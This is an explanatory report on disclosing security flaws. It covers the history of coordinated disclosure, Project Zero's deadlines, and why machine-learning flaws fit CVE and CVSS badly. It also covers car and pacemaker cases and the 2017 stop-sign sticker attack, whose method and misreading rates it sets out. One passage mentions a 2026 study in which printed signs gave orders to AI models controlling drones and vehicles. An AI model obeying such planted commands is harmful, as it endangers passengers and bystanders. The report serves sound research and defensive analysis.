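# Disclosing security flaws in machine-learning products: how researchers warn vendors and the public without exaggerating the risk

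## How security flaws are disclosed, and why machine-learning flaws fit the process badly

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a product's maker, and eventually the public, about a security weakness in the product. The people who do this are mostly academics, independent researchers and staff of security companies. Over about three decades, with much argument, they and the software industry have settled on customs about whom to tell first, how long to wait and how much to publish. Researchers now apply the same customs to products that rely on machine learning, such as chatbots and the cameras that read road signs for cars. In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The customs fit these products badly, and a case where they fit well will help show why.

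In this report, a vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security property that a product's users or makers rely on. A flaw is any behaviour of a model that its makers did not intend, whether or not it is a vulnerability. The vendor is whoever makes or sells the product, usually a company, though for some free software it is a single volunteer.

### One flaw from report to publication

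On 10 August 2026, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, reported five to Oracle in VirtualBox, a program that runs one operating system inside another. Project Zero's public log, *Reporting Transparency*, lists the dates. Any of the five can serve as an example of ordinary disclosure.

The usual account of the steps comes from a guide by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of extracts published by HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes, lists six phases. In the first, discovery, a finder notices the weakness. The finder then reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor does not answer or several vendors share the problem. For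 VirtualBox, the report began an embargo, during which finder and vendor both keep the details private. Since 2025, Project Zero has publicly disclosed the existence of each report within about a week. The team's announcement limits the notice to the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires (Willis, 2025).

Next, the vendor's analysts try to reproduce the flaw and rank it against everything else in the queue, which the guide calls validation and triage. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The next step is remediation, ideally with a patch, which is a change to the code that removes the weakness. Oracle shipped one on 15 September, 36 days after the report. The vendor, or another body authorised to issue identifiers, normally also enters a flaw of this kind in CVE, the public catalogue that gives each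 recognised software vulnerability a common identifier.

The next phase is publication. Under its *90+30 policy*, in force that summer, Project Zero published technical details 30 days after a timely patch, which for VirtualBox meant 15 October. If Oracle had not released a patch by 8 November, day 90, Project Zero would have published the details then. The last phase is deployment, when users install the patch, and the earlier phases don't protect them until they do.

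In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), researchers report a flaw privately to the vendor, then publish it after a fix or an agreed date. The main alternative, full disclosure, is to publish everything immediately, whether or not a fix exists. CVD works well for software like VirtualBox because one vendor controls the code and can change it to remove the flaw permanently.

### The quarrel over "information anarchy"

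In the early years of computer networks, researchers reported flaws privately to the vendor and waited. In his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2001) wrote that CERT, founded in 1988, published nothing until a fix existed, so vendors had no reason to hurry and many vulnerabilities stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public. A promise not to sue, prosecute or ban people who search for flaws in good faith is now called safe harbour. In the 1990s, frustrated researchers began posting their findings to mailing lists, especially Bugtraq, sometimes with exploit code, a program that carries out the attack. By 2001, CERT was giving vendors 45 days before publishing.

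That October, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, criticised the practice of publishing exploits in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He pointed to five worms, programs that spread themselves between machines, which had done billions of dollars of damage within a year. All five used vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and some reused the published code down to the file names. Publication had not frightened users into protecting themselves either, since few had installed the patches, which had been available for up to a year. Culp argued that an administrator no more needs to know how an exploit works than a person with a headache needs to know how to cause one. He wanted researchers to keep discussing vulnerabilities, but to describe the effect and the remedy without explaining how to carry out the attack.

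Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Levy (2001), who moderated Bugtraq, answered that Culp had "entirely missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". A columnist in The Register (2001) objected that administrators of larger networks need exploit code to check their own machines. Schneier's answer focused on vendors' incentives. A vendor can deny the problem if a researcher publishes only a vague warning, or call it theoretical if the researcher publishes the science without code. The case for secrecy also depends on the researcher having found the flaw first, but attackers may have known about it for months.

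Schneier compared the two positions by plotting the danger from a vulnerability against time. The danger rises as more people learn of the vulnerability, jumps when someone writes an exploit, and falls after a patch, though never to zero. He called the area under this curve the window of exposure. Culp wanted to shrink it by keeping the danger low, while his opponents wanted to shorten the time the danger lasts. Which approach works better is a factual question, and the answer can differ between kinds of product.

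Culp had good evidence that published exploits helped the people who wrote the worms, but it gives less support to embargoes. If patches had been out for up to a year, an embargo that ended with the patch would have stopped none of the five worms, and only withholding the exploits indefinitely could have helped. Levy conceded more than most people on his side. He wrote on Bugtraq that detailed disclosure benefits people who keep up with security and, in the short term, hurts those who do not. He doubted that the first group would give up that benefit for the sake of the second.

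The episode also left a dispute over the term "responsible disclosure", which Microsoft coined, according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. Large companies and security vendors welcomed Culp's appeal and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). The word "responsible" prejudges who is at fault, because a researcher who publishes after a vendor has ignored the report for a year is irresponsible by definition, while the vendor has no matching obligation. "Coordinated" describes a procedure without assigning blame. Schneier was willing to call disclosure responsible or irresponsible, but his tests concerned conduct. He opposed publishing vulnerabilities without real evidence, and he opposed publishing ones in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody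 can easily fix and whose exploitation would do serious harm. The second test is awkward to apply to a car that recognises signs by machine learning.

### Ninety days, then thirty

Project Zero gave vendors 90 days and then published the flaw, whether or not they had fixed it. Google (2015) counted 154 bugs that vendors had fixed up to then, 85% of them within the deadline. By January 2020 the team put the share of its reports fixed in time at 97.7%, according to Security Magazine. After reviewing nine years of its own data, the Zero Day Initiative, a similar programme then run by HP, cut its limit from 180 days to 120. Its manager, Brian Gorenc, told eWeek that vendors had adapted to deadlines by patching faster.

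These figures make it plausible that the threat of publication speeds up patching, but they are weak evidence for how much. They come from the organisations that set the deadlines and include no comparison group of vendors without a deadline. Vendors may have been getting quicker over those years anyway. The 2015 figure also leaves out bugs that were still unfixed.

In 2020 Project Zero began publishing the details of flaws on day 90 even when a patch had come out early, so that a vendor who patched sooner gave its users more time to install the patch. The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period before disclosing security* reported that the team saw no significant shift in how fast vendors worked. Vendors therefore seem to respond much more to the deadline than to a reward for beating it. Project Zero later replaced the rule with "90+30", which held back the details for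 a further 30 days if the vendor had patched in time (Willis, 2021).

On 13 November 2026 the team changed its policy again. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team will publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whatever the vendor has done. The period falls to 60 days from 2 February 2027 and to 30 days from 3 January 2028. All her reasons concern large language models. She argues that attackers using them find the same bugs sooner, so flaws stay secret for less time. Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, which makes the extra month after the patch nearly useless. If she is right, Culp's remedy is also much less effective, because the patch now shows attackers how to exploit the flaw. She adds that the team finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each.

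Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. The company, which makes the Claude models and uses them to look for vulnerabilities, will cut its own disclosure period in January 2027 from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The two policies differ on whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because a bug's severity does not change how likely attackers are to find it. She is right about the likelihood, but the expected harm of waiting is the likelihood multiplied by the damage, so severity still matters. Her position is easier to defend for Project Zero, which files only bugs of substantial severity.

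The rate of rediscovery is harder to determine. Anthropic reports that it is rising but gives no figure. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023 in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for eligible reports. Some of that increase may only reflect a larger number of reports overall.

The shorter periods have critics. Vendors whom Project Zero consulted feared that a sudden change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes, that engineers would fix Project Zero's bugs before more serious ones, and that vendors with no hope of meeting the limit would stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. Project Zero's log gives these concerns some support.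 Of the 57 reports from 2026 that it listed as closed on 3 November, only 19 had taken 30 days or less, and the VirtualBox patch, at 36 days, would have missed a 30-day deadline. Six other reports, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products, had passed their deadline without a fix.

Both organisations allow exceptions for problems that nobody can patch in a month. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in processor design, and Anthropic will negotiate when a flaw affects critical infrastructure or requires a change to a technical specification. Many machine-learning flaws are similarly hard to fix quickly.

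### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign". Its makers train it on many labelled pictures, repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, often millions of them, to reduce its mistakes. The standard method is gradient descent. An attacker can leave those numbers unchanged and use the same arithmetic to find and make the changes to a picture that would increase the error most. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered so that a model gives the wrong output. If *f* is the classifier and *x* the picture, the attacker wants a change δ, no larger than some limit ε, for which *f*(*x* + δ) differs from *f*(*x*). If ε is small enough, a person may see no difference between the two pictures.

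Changing an object in the street is harder than changing a digital file, because the alteration has to survive distance, angle, light and the camera's processing. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) discusses one that worked, a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used programs for detecting people in images.

How hard the attack is depends on how much access the attacker has. An attacker with full access has a copy of the model and can do the calculation directly. One with query access can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, which is slower but still feasible. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the attack on a model open to inspection, then tries it on a closed product in the hope that both make the same mistake. Success on the first model does not prove that the attack works on the closed product, and much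 bad reporting comes from skipping that second test.

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do, but two professions use the term differently, which causes trouble. Spring and colleagues, who work in security and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, point out that in machine-learning research a threat model is a declared assumption, such as a limit on how much the attacker may change each pixel, while for people who defend computer networks it is a finding about what attackers can do or have done. The pixel limit makes the mathematics manageable, but few real attackers would respect it, because someone who can alter a file can usually alter it as much as they like. A paper can therefore be correct under its own threat model and still give a driver, for example, almost no useful information.

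For cars, the harm also depends on how much of the driving the car does. The engineering body SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help. At level 1 the car steers or controls its speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. At level 3 the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver must take over on request. A level 4 car doesn't need the driver to take over within its limits, and a level 5 car drives itself in all conditions. Driver-assistance systems stop at level 2, where the driver can still correct the car if it misreads a sign. That gives some protection, but less if the driver has come to trust the car.

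### A CVE number for a learning algorithm

Scanning software relies on CVE numbers, which also affect what US federal agencies patch. Federal rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and agencies usually take "known" to mean listed in a national database that only includes flaws with CVE numbers. Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received these numbers. Their test case was a real CERT/CC notice, published without a CVE number, warning that an attacker can force classifiers trained by gradient descent to make arbitrary errors.

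No company or standards body maintains gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, and no list exists of the products that use it. Someone who finds a flaw and wants to warn vendors privately therefore cannot know whom to contact. Under the CVE rules, if there is no secure way to implement a design, every product that follows it shares a single CVE number. That works for a broken communications protocol because a standards body can fix the protocol and everyone else can adopt the fix.

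It is also harder to define a failure in a machine-learning product. If ordinary software mishandles a certain input, it has a defect, and the vendor would agree. A classifier normally gets some share of its inputs wrong, and the vendor sells it knowing this, so a single misread sign is not in itself a defect. Spring and colleagues suggest treating an acceptable error rate as the security policy, which an attacker violates by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. This is sensible but hard to apply, because the error rate depends on which inputs are counted. A camera might misread one in a thousand signs on ordinary roads but nine in ten that carry a particular sticker. If very few signs carry the sticker, the overall rate barely changes, so the vendor can truthfully cite about one in a thousand while the researcher truthfully cites nine in ten.

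Repair is harder still. Security practitioners distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the weakness in place but makes it harder to exploit. A trained model has no faulty lines of code to replace. The vendor can retrain it with the pictures it misread, but the new version may read those correctly and still fail on a slightly different sticker, or on something the old version handled well. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its makers had defended it, and that researchers had quickly shown most published advice on defence to be inadequate. They did find one CVE entry that retraining had apparently resolved, for Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner. Apple said only that it had improved its machine-learning models, so outsiders could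 not tell how much of the problem this had fixed.

Even for conventional code, Project Zero and the vendor often needed several exchanges to agree on whether a bug was fixed. Under Silvanovich's new policy, the publication deadline no longer depends on the answer, but a researcher who has to tell a car's owners whether last month's update made it safe still needs one.

Severity scores can also mislead. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm can be used in almost any product. Spring and colleagues scored the flaw in the gradient-descent notice. In their worst case, an attacker could act over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without a login or any help from the user. The damage could spread from the classifier to the machine that uses it, such as a car that changes lanes and crashes. The score was 10.0, the maximum. They thought this was probably unreasonable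 and suspected a problem with the scoring system, but a reporter who saw only the score would have grounds for an alarming headline.

Security researchers mostly warn the vendor before publishing a flaw, but machine-learning researchers, at least in 2020, tended to publish without warning anyone. They did so partly because the general problem had been public for years and partly because publishing quickly helps academic careers. Spring and colleagues thought the two practices would almost certainly conflict, but declined to predict the outcome.

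They tried a second version of the experiment, in which the CVE number is assigned to a particular trained model. The T-shirt pattern would then be a vulnerability in two named detectors, and the advice could be more specific, such as requiring staff to wear a uniform or switching to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern does not easily fool. But developers often copy and adapt popular models, most entries would still score above 9, and researchers who thought a CVE number would harm their reputation might stop sharing their models. The paper makes no firm recommendation. A literal reading of the CVE rules favoured giving the gradient-descent notice a number, but several CERT/CC analysts preferred to list it as a general type of weakness, because many organisations must fix numbered vulnerabilities promptly and there was no fix to install. Later proposals for reporting AI flaws start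 from much the same difficulty.

### False alarm and false reassurance

A researcher who publicizes a finding of this kind can mislead people by overstating or understating the danger. A false alarm claims more danger than the evidence supports, as when a result obtained on a laptop is reported as a way for anyone to crash cars. It damages the vendor's reputation and takes up its engineers' time. Drivers may also be worse off if they switch off a system that was, on balance, helping them, and the next researcher with a real problem will find it harder to be heard. The person who raised the alarm is often harmed least. Schneier noted in 2001 that people often publish vulnerabilities for publicity, and fairly added that a selfish motive does not make the information bad.

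False reassurance more often starts with the vendor. In Schneier's example, the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in an Intel system for protecting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution, and Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical. Buyers had no evidence to help them decide whom to believe. Researchers can make the same mistake by reporting that a product is safe because one sticker failed to fool it, or that an update has fixed it because the old sticker no longer works. The harm then falls on users, and with cars also on pedestrians and other drivers who never chose the product. The mistake is discovered late, perhaps only after an accident, whereas a vendor has a strong reason to expose a false alarm at once.

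The usual argument for publishing a flaw is that it forces a patch. That argument is weaker when no patch exists, and Schneier's rule about critical systems that nobody can easily fix would then seem to favour silence. But people can often take some precautions without a patch. A driver who learns that the car's camera can misread an altered speed sign can keep reading the signs, and doesn't need exploit code to do that.

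## Three precedents from cars and medical devices

Researchers tried to apply the customs of software disclosure to cars and heart implants before anyone had to report a car camera that misreads road signs. The flaws were in conventional chips and software, so nobody had to argue about what counts as a defect in a trained model. The researchers still clashed with manufacturers, because repairs were slow and expensive and a published attack might help someone steal a car or injure a patient.

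### The immobiliser paper

An immobiliser keeps a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key gives the right reply to a coded challenge. In 2012 Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege, then at Radboud University in the Netherlands, studied Megamos Crypto, one of the most widely used immobilisers. Local police had told them about car thefts that nobody could explain. The chip's maker kept the cipher secret, but the researchers worked it out from a copy in the software of a key-programming tool on sale for €1,000.

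*Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes three ways to recover the secret number stored in a car key and so imitate the key. One exploits the cipher itself and threatens every car that uses the chip, but it takes a great deal of computing. The other two need less computing but depend on careless settings. Many keys let anyone rewrite their memory, and some carmakers had set the first third of the secret number to zeros. Using the rewritable memory, the team recovered the numbers of several cars and started the engines, which took about half an hour. But every method needs short-range radio contact with both the key and the car. A parking valet could get that contact, as could a thief whose accomplice stands next to the owner, but a thief who finds an unattended car in the street could not.

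The researchers also had to choose whom to tell. The French company Thales had designed the cipher and licensed it to a Swiss chip maker, EM Microelectronic. Delphi built EM's chips into immobilisers for Volkswagen and other carmakers, according to Communications of the ACM (2013). The researchers told EM in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present the paper at USENIX Security. The usual notice for hardware was six months. EM was slow to respond, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. Volkswagen sued in London, where it could bring the case because Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham.

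On 25 June the High Court granted an interim injunction, a ban that holds until a full trial. According to a legal blog's commentary, *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), Mr Justice Birss thought Volkswagen and Thales would probably prove a breach of confidence, because the programming tool had "murky" origins that the researchers had made little effort to check. He gave weight to academic freedom, but more to the thefts he expected, and he dismissed the researchers' appeal to responsible disclosure as self-justification. His order allowed them to publish a redacted version, but they withdrew the paper and gave a talk in August 2013 that left out the technical core.

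Two academics at Royal Holloway, Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson, replied that the judge had misunderstood "responsible disclosure", which, as researchers used the term, included a publication date fixed in advance. Unlike the judge, a Dutch court had sided with the researchers in 2008, when the chip maker NXP tried to stop the same Radboud group from publishing flaws in a public-transport card. The court relied on freedom of expression and found that the researchers had handled the disclosure carefully.

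Negotiations between lawyers made no progress for a long time. At an informal meeting in London in autumn 2014, Volkswagen agreed to publication if the researchers removed one sentence describing part of the chip's calculations. Bart Jacobs, who led the Radboud group, told the Dutch trade publication Computable that the cut made it harder to reconstruct the whole algorithm but left the science intact. The paper appeared in August 2015.

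The two years of secrecy had no clear benefit for car owners. Ross Anderson, a security professor at Cambridge, had objected that the injunction would not stop criminals and would keep honest people from knowing what the problem was. The legal blog answered that Volkswagen and Thales knew about the problem and could fix it. They could improve new cars, and EM did take measures against the careless settings. But according to NL Times' *Dutch researchers* (2015), Volkswagen and the Dutch motor industry association agreed that replacing the keys and immobilisers in millions of existing cars was impossible. Even some later cars kept the chip. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) lists a 2014 Seat Ibiza, from a Volkswagen brand, among the cars tested. The injunction may have kept the details of the attack from some thieves, but nobody has shown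 how many.

Volkswagen's account of the danger also changed. According to IT Pro's *The curious case of Volkswagen's fight with the car hacking scientists*, Volkswagen told the court in 2013 that publication would make millions of cars easier to steal, while Radboud insisted that a thief would need further information. By 2015 Volkswagen was arguing much as Radboud had. It told Dutch reporters that a thief needed an authorised key and recordings of two successful starts, so its older cars were "in principle protected against theft". Those conditions are roughly right for the attack on the cipher, but valets and car-hire staff can easily meet them, so the reassurance was false.

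Press reports both overstated and understated the problem. Matthews (2015), in *Volkswagen spent years hiding this huge security flaw*, repeated a Bloomberg figure that keyless theft made up 42% of stolen vehicles in London. That figure covers keyless theft in general, so it doesn't measure the effect of the Megamos flaw. The same article referred to "thousands of cars", although Volkswagen alone had put the immobiliser in millions. Tatarevic (2015), in *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw*, dated the researchers' notice to May 2013, which left out the six months in which EM had known about the flaw and made the researchers look hastier than they were.

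### A Jeep on the highway

In 2010 academics showed that anyone who could send messages on a car's internal network could stop its engine or interfere with its brakes. Sceptics replied that an attacker with that kind of access could cut a cable instead. A year later the academics broke into a car remotely, but did not say which one. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how the argument continued. The security researchers Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller had taken control of a Ford and a Toyota by connecting directly to the cars' networks. Toyota answered that its concern was wireless attacks from outside the vehicle, and that its systems were "robust and secure". The two men then bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, largely to show that a remote attack could work on an unaltered car.

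The Jeep's radio had a mobile connection through the Sprint network, and its maker had mistakenly left a port open, so strangers could send the radio commands. The radio was also linked to the networks that carry commands to the engine, brakes and steering, although reaching them took further work. On 21 July 2015 Wired published Andy Greenberg's account, summarised by Sophos (2015), of driving the Jeep while Miller and Valasek took control of it remotely. They cut the transmission while he was on a public highway in St Louis. The drivers around him had not agreed to the attack, and Greenberg had agreed without knowing what form it would take.

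Some reports left out important limits on the attack. SecurityWeek's *Feedback Friday* said an attacker could control the steering, while The Truth About Cars' *Security Flaw in Uconnect Lets Hackers Remotely Kill Jeep's Engine* (2015) noted that this worked only when the car was in reverse. CERT/CC was more careful, explaining in its notice that an attacker needed access to Sprint's network and that the cars' safety systems reduced the danger without removing it, but it also warned of possible fatal injuries.

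Fiat Chrysler, which makes Jeeps, had plenty of warning. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) reported that the company acknowledged having been in contact with the two men for a year. An outside security test had identified the problem even earlier, in January 2014, 18 months before the recall, according to the chronology that the company's American arm, FCA US (2015), filed with the safety regulator. A spokesman quoted by Claims Journal (2015) said that the company had not known "the precise means" of the attack until the month before. That may be true, but the company could have known that a port was open without knowing exactly how the attack worked.

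Miller and Valasek planned to publish only part of their exploit at the Black Hat security conference that August. They held back the rewritten software for one of the radio's chips, which had taken them months to work out. Fiat Chrysler still condemned the release of "how-to information", much as Culp had in 2001. A patch already existed when the Wired story appeared, but owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer.

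The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says it received the researchers' report on 20 July. By 23 July Sprint had blocked remote access to the port, and Fiat Chrysler had filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. FCA US's *Statement* (2015) stressed that the block required no action from owners. In a later filing, FCA US told NHTSA that the block removed the risk of long-range hacking, and that it knew of no unlawful remote hack of any of its vehicles. The recall eventually covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). About 80% had been repaired by July 2016 and nearly 99% a year later, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). Without Sprint's block, hundreds of thousands of cars would have stayed exposed for months.

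Critics called the highway drive reckless, since a car that loses power in fast traffic can cause a crash. Defenders answered that carmakers had dismissed five years of quieter work, and that the recall came two days after the story. The dates partly support the defenders, because Fiat Chrysler had gone 18 months without recalling any cars. But the regulator already had the researchers' report, and the Black Hat talk was two weeks away, so the company would have been under pressure even without the article. The recall also didn't depend on using a highway, since a film of the same attack on a closed track would have proved the same flaw in the same unaltered car. Using a real highway mainly made the story more frightening, and it put bystanders at risk.

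Reports of the danger also continued after the danger had passed. When Miller and Valasek released all their car research, Hackaday's *Car Security Experts Dump All Their Research and Vulnerabilities Online* (2017) said that the patch had given them even more control of the Jeep. But their later attacks required a laptop connected to the car by cable, the limitation sceptics had pointed to in 2010.

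### A security report and a bet against the shares

On 25 August 2016 the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that pacemakers and defibrillators made by St. Jude Medical were open to attack. It had sold the company's shares short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The findings came from MedSec, a small security company that had not told St. Jude beforehand and would receive part of any profit. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, argued that St. Jude had a record of neglecting security and would have buried a private report. The shares fell about 5% that day.

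The main target was Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that reads data from a patient's implant and sends it to the clinic. Muddy Waters left out technical details, which protected patients but made its claims hard to check. University of Michigan researchers, including medical device security specialist Kevin Fu, tested the claim that an attack had crashed an implant. Muddy Waters had offered a screen of error messages as evidence. The Michigan team got the same messages from a defibrillator that nobody had attacked, because these messages appear whenever the device isn't connected to a heart. The team called the report inconclusive, not false. St. Jude sued the investment firm for defamation, as JD Supra noted.

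On 9 January 2017, US agencies confirmed that the transmitter was vulnerable. *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credits MedSec with the finding. The transmitter and St. Jude's website did not verify each other's identity, so an attacker could interfere with their communication. The advisory rates the severity at 8.9 out of 10, but adds that an attack would require a high level of skill and that no public exploit was known. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, warned that an attacker could use an altered transmitter to drain an implant's battery or deliver inappropriate shocks. It knew of no patients who had been harmed, and St. Jude called the risk "extremely low", according to Dworetzky (2017).

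None of this confirmed the crash that Muddy Waters had shown. Articles such as *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude's Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter* (Fornell, 2017) could easily leave readers thinking that the FDA had endorsed everything in the original report. The system was insecure, as MedSec had said, but the Michigan researchers were right that the evidence was weak.

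St. Jude released a patch for the transmitter the same day, and the FDA advised that the benefits of the devices outweighed the risks. MedSec objected, with some justification, that serious flaws remained, as RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported. In August 2017 the company, by then part of Abbott, issued new software for 465,000 pacemakers in the United States that required authorisation from any device communicating with them. The recall consisted of this update, which a clinic could install in minutes without removing the pacemaker, but the headline of BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) could have led a patient to expect surgery.

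As with Schneier's publicity seekers, MedSec's motive did not make its findings wrong. Bug bounties also pay finders, but for reports that the vendor can use to fix something. A short seller profits when the share price falls, and a frightening claim can lower the price even if it is inaccurate. Patients had to live with knowing of a possible danger for four and a half months before the first patch arrived. Nobody knows whether St. Jude would have acted as quickly on a private report, because MedSec never sent one.

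### What the rules ask

Copyright law was one obstacle to this kind of research in the United States. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software in cars. In October 2015 the Librarian of Congress granted a temporary exemption for good-faith security research on vehicles, starting a year later. Researchers must have acquired the vehicle lawfully and must use what they learn mainly to improve safety or security. They must also work in a setting designed to avoid harm to anyone, which would probably rule out a highway in traffic.

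The exemption comes up for renewal every three years. In 2018 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, supported renewal because researchers would otherwise face "the chilling effect of potential litigation". But the exemption removes only one legal risk. It would not have helped against Volkswagen's claim, which rested on confidentiality. It also gives no immunity from anti-hacking laws, which often fail to distinguish good-faith researchers from criminals, as Lawfare explains.

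NHTSA published voluntary cybersecurity guidance for carmakers in October 2016 and revised it in 2022. Among other things, NHTSA recommends that companies adopt a policy explaining how outside researchers can report a vulnerability, and that they share what they learn with the rest of the industry. A researcher with a finding like Miller and Valasek's should therefore know where to report it, but the guidance gives that researcher no right to a reply or a repair.

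United Nations Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, is binding in the countries that apply it, which include European Union members but not the United States. A maker must show an approval authority that it manages cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from its suppliers. It must also watch for attacks and new vulnerabilities, respond to them, and report to the authority at least once a year. Without approval, it cannot sell new models. The European Union applied the rule to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. If the rule had applied in 2012, Volkswagen would have had a much stronger reason to make sure that EM passed on the researchers' warning. However, the regulation does not protect researchers from being sued.

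### Two million anti-theft devices

Cars also contain equipment that their makers did not install. In July 2026, computer scientists at the University of California San Diego warned that at least 2.2 million cars have an anti-theft device that a stranger could use to unlock them. Claims Journal's *2M Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers at Higher Theft Risk* (2026) carried the university's announcement. Dealers fit the device under the dashboard to track their stock, then offer it to the buyer as a paid extra with a phone app. The device stays active even if the buyer declines. All of these devices, known as KARR or SWDS, share one secret key, so the researchers had to crack it only once. An attacker with the key can unlock the doors over Bluetooth from up to five yards away, or prevent a parked car from starting.

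The team told the manufacturers and NHTSA. Acrisure, which makes the device, released a patch on 20 July, a week before Claims Journal carried the warning. The announcement has instructions for owners to look for a sticker on the driver's window and install the update through the app. It omits how the team broke the device, so that thieves cannot repeat the work. The secrecy was probably only partial, though, because the announcement also included plans for talks in August on how the team had reverse-engineered the device.

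The claims about the risk are mostly careful. The announcement explains that a thief who unlocked the doors would still need other tools to start the engine. It also distinguishes the Acrisure device from a similar one made by Rockledge, which "may also be vulnerable" but only to an attacker who is nearby when the owner uses it. The researchers could not confirm this with Rockledge, which had not answered them. The study identified 1.4 million cars, and the total of 2.2 million is an estimate from later analysis. The announcement gives no example of a thief using the flaw, so the "higher theft risk" in the headline is a judgement about what thieves could do.

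Publication was necessary here because owners have to install the patch themselves. Someone who turned down the app at the dealership has no reason to install an update for it, and may not know the device is there. These owners need to know what to look for and install. Withholding the method gives them some time, though perhaps not much. If Silvanovich is right about how quickly attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch, someone else may soon recover the shared key, and cars without the update will then be easy to unlock.

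## Stop-sign stickers in 2017 and printed commands in 2026: laboratory results in the press

Unlike the flaws in the immobilisers, the Jeep and the pacemakers, those shown in two well-publicised studies of machine learning had no obvious manufacturer to receive a report and eventually make a repair. In 2017 a team from four American universities put stickers on a stop sign and got image classifiers to read it as a speed limit sign. In a study that reached the motoring press in 2026, another team used printed signs to give orders to AI models that control drones and vehicles. Both teams attacked research systems, not cars on sale, so no carmaker could issue a patch. The public's understanding of the danger therefore depended almost entirely on how the researchers, and then reporters, described the results.

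### What the stickers fooled

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) asked whether an adversarial example could work on a real object seen from changing distances and angles. They knew of no public classifier for American road signs, so they trained their own on a public collection of photographs. It distinguished 17 common sign types and got 91% of its test pictures right. They also attacked a second classifier, which they built from a published design and trained on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. It was right 95.7% of the time.

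The team had full access to both models. For each attack, their software used photographs of the sign from many positions to search for one pattern that would, on average, push a model towards a chosen wrong answer. An attacker cannot repaint the background, so the pattern had to stay within the sign. The team printed one pattern as a full-size poster that looked like a faded stop sign. They cut others into stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" or like plain rectangles. They expected people to take the stickers for vandalism, but did not test this.

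The researchers photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The first classifier read the sign as a 45 mph limit in all 15 photographs of the poster, all 15 of the rectangles and 10 of the 15 of the words. They then fixed a smartphone to a car, filmed while driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph, and tested every tenth frame. The same classifier misread the poster in all 37 frames and the rectangles in 28 of 33, or 84.8%. The second classifier, tested on rectangles designed to fool it, read the sign as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of 15 photographs and 28 of 32 frames.

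These are high rates from small samples. The 100% that many reports repeated is based on 15 photographs of one sign. Neighbouring frames from the same drive look alike, so 33 of them are weaker evidence than 33 separate drives would be.

The more important limit is that the car in the experiment carried a phone to film the signs and did not read them itself. After the drive, the researchers cropped each frame to the sign, shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels and gave it to the classifier. They left the rest of a self-driving car's control system out of the paper's scope. They also acknowledged that future cars might look up sign locations in a database, though it can be out of date and will not include temporary signs at roadworks.

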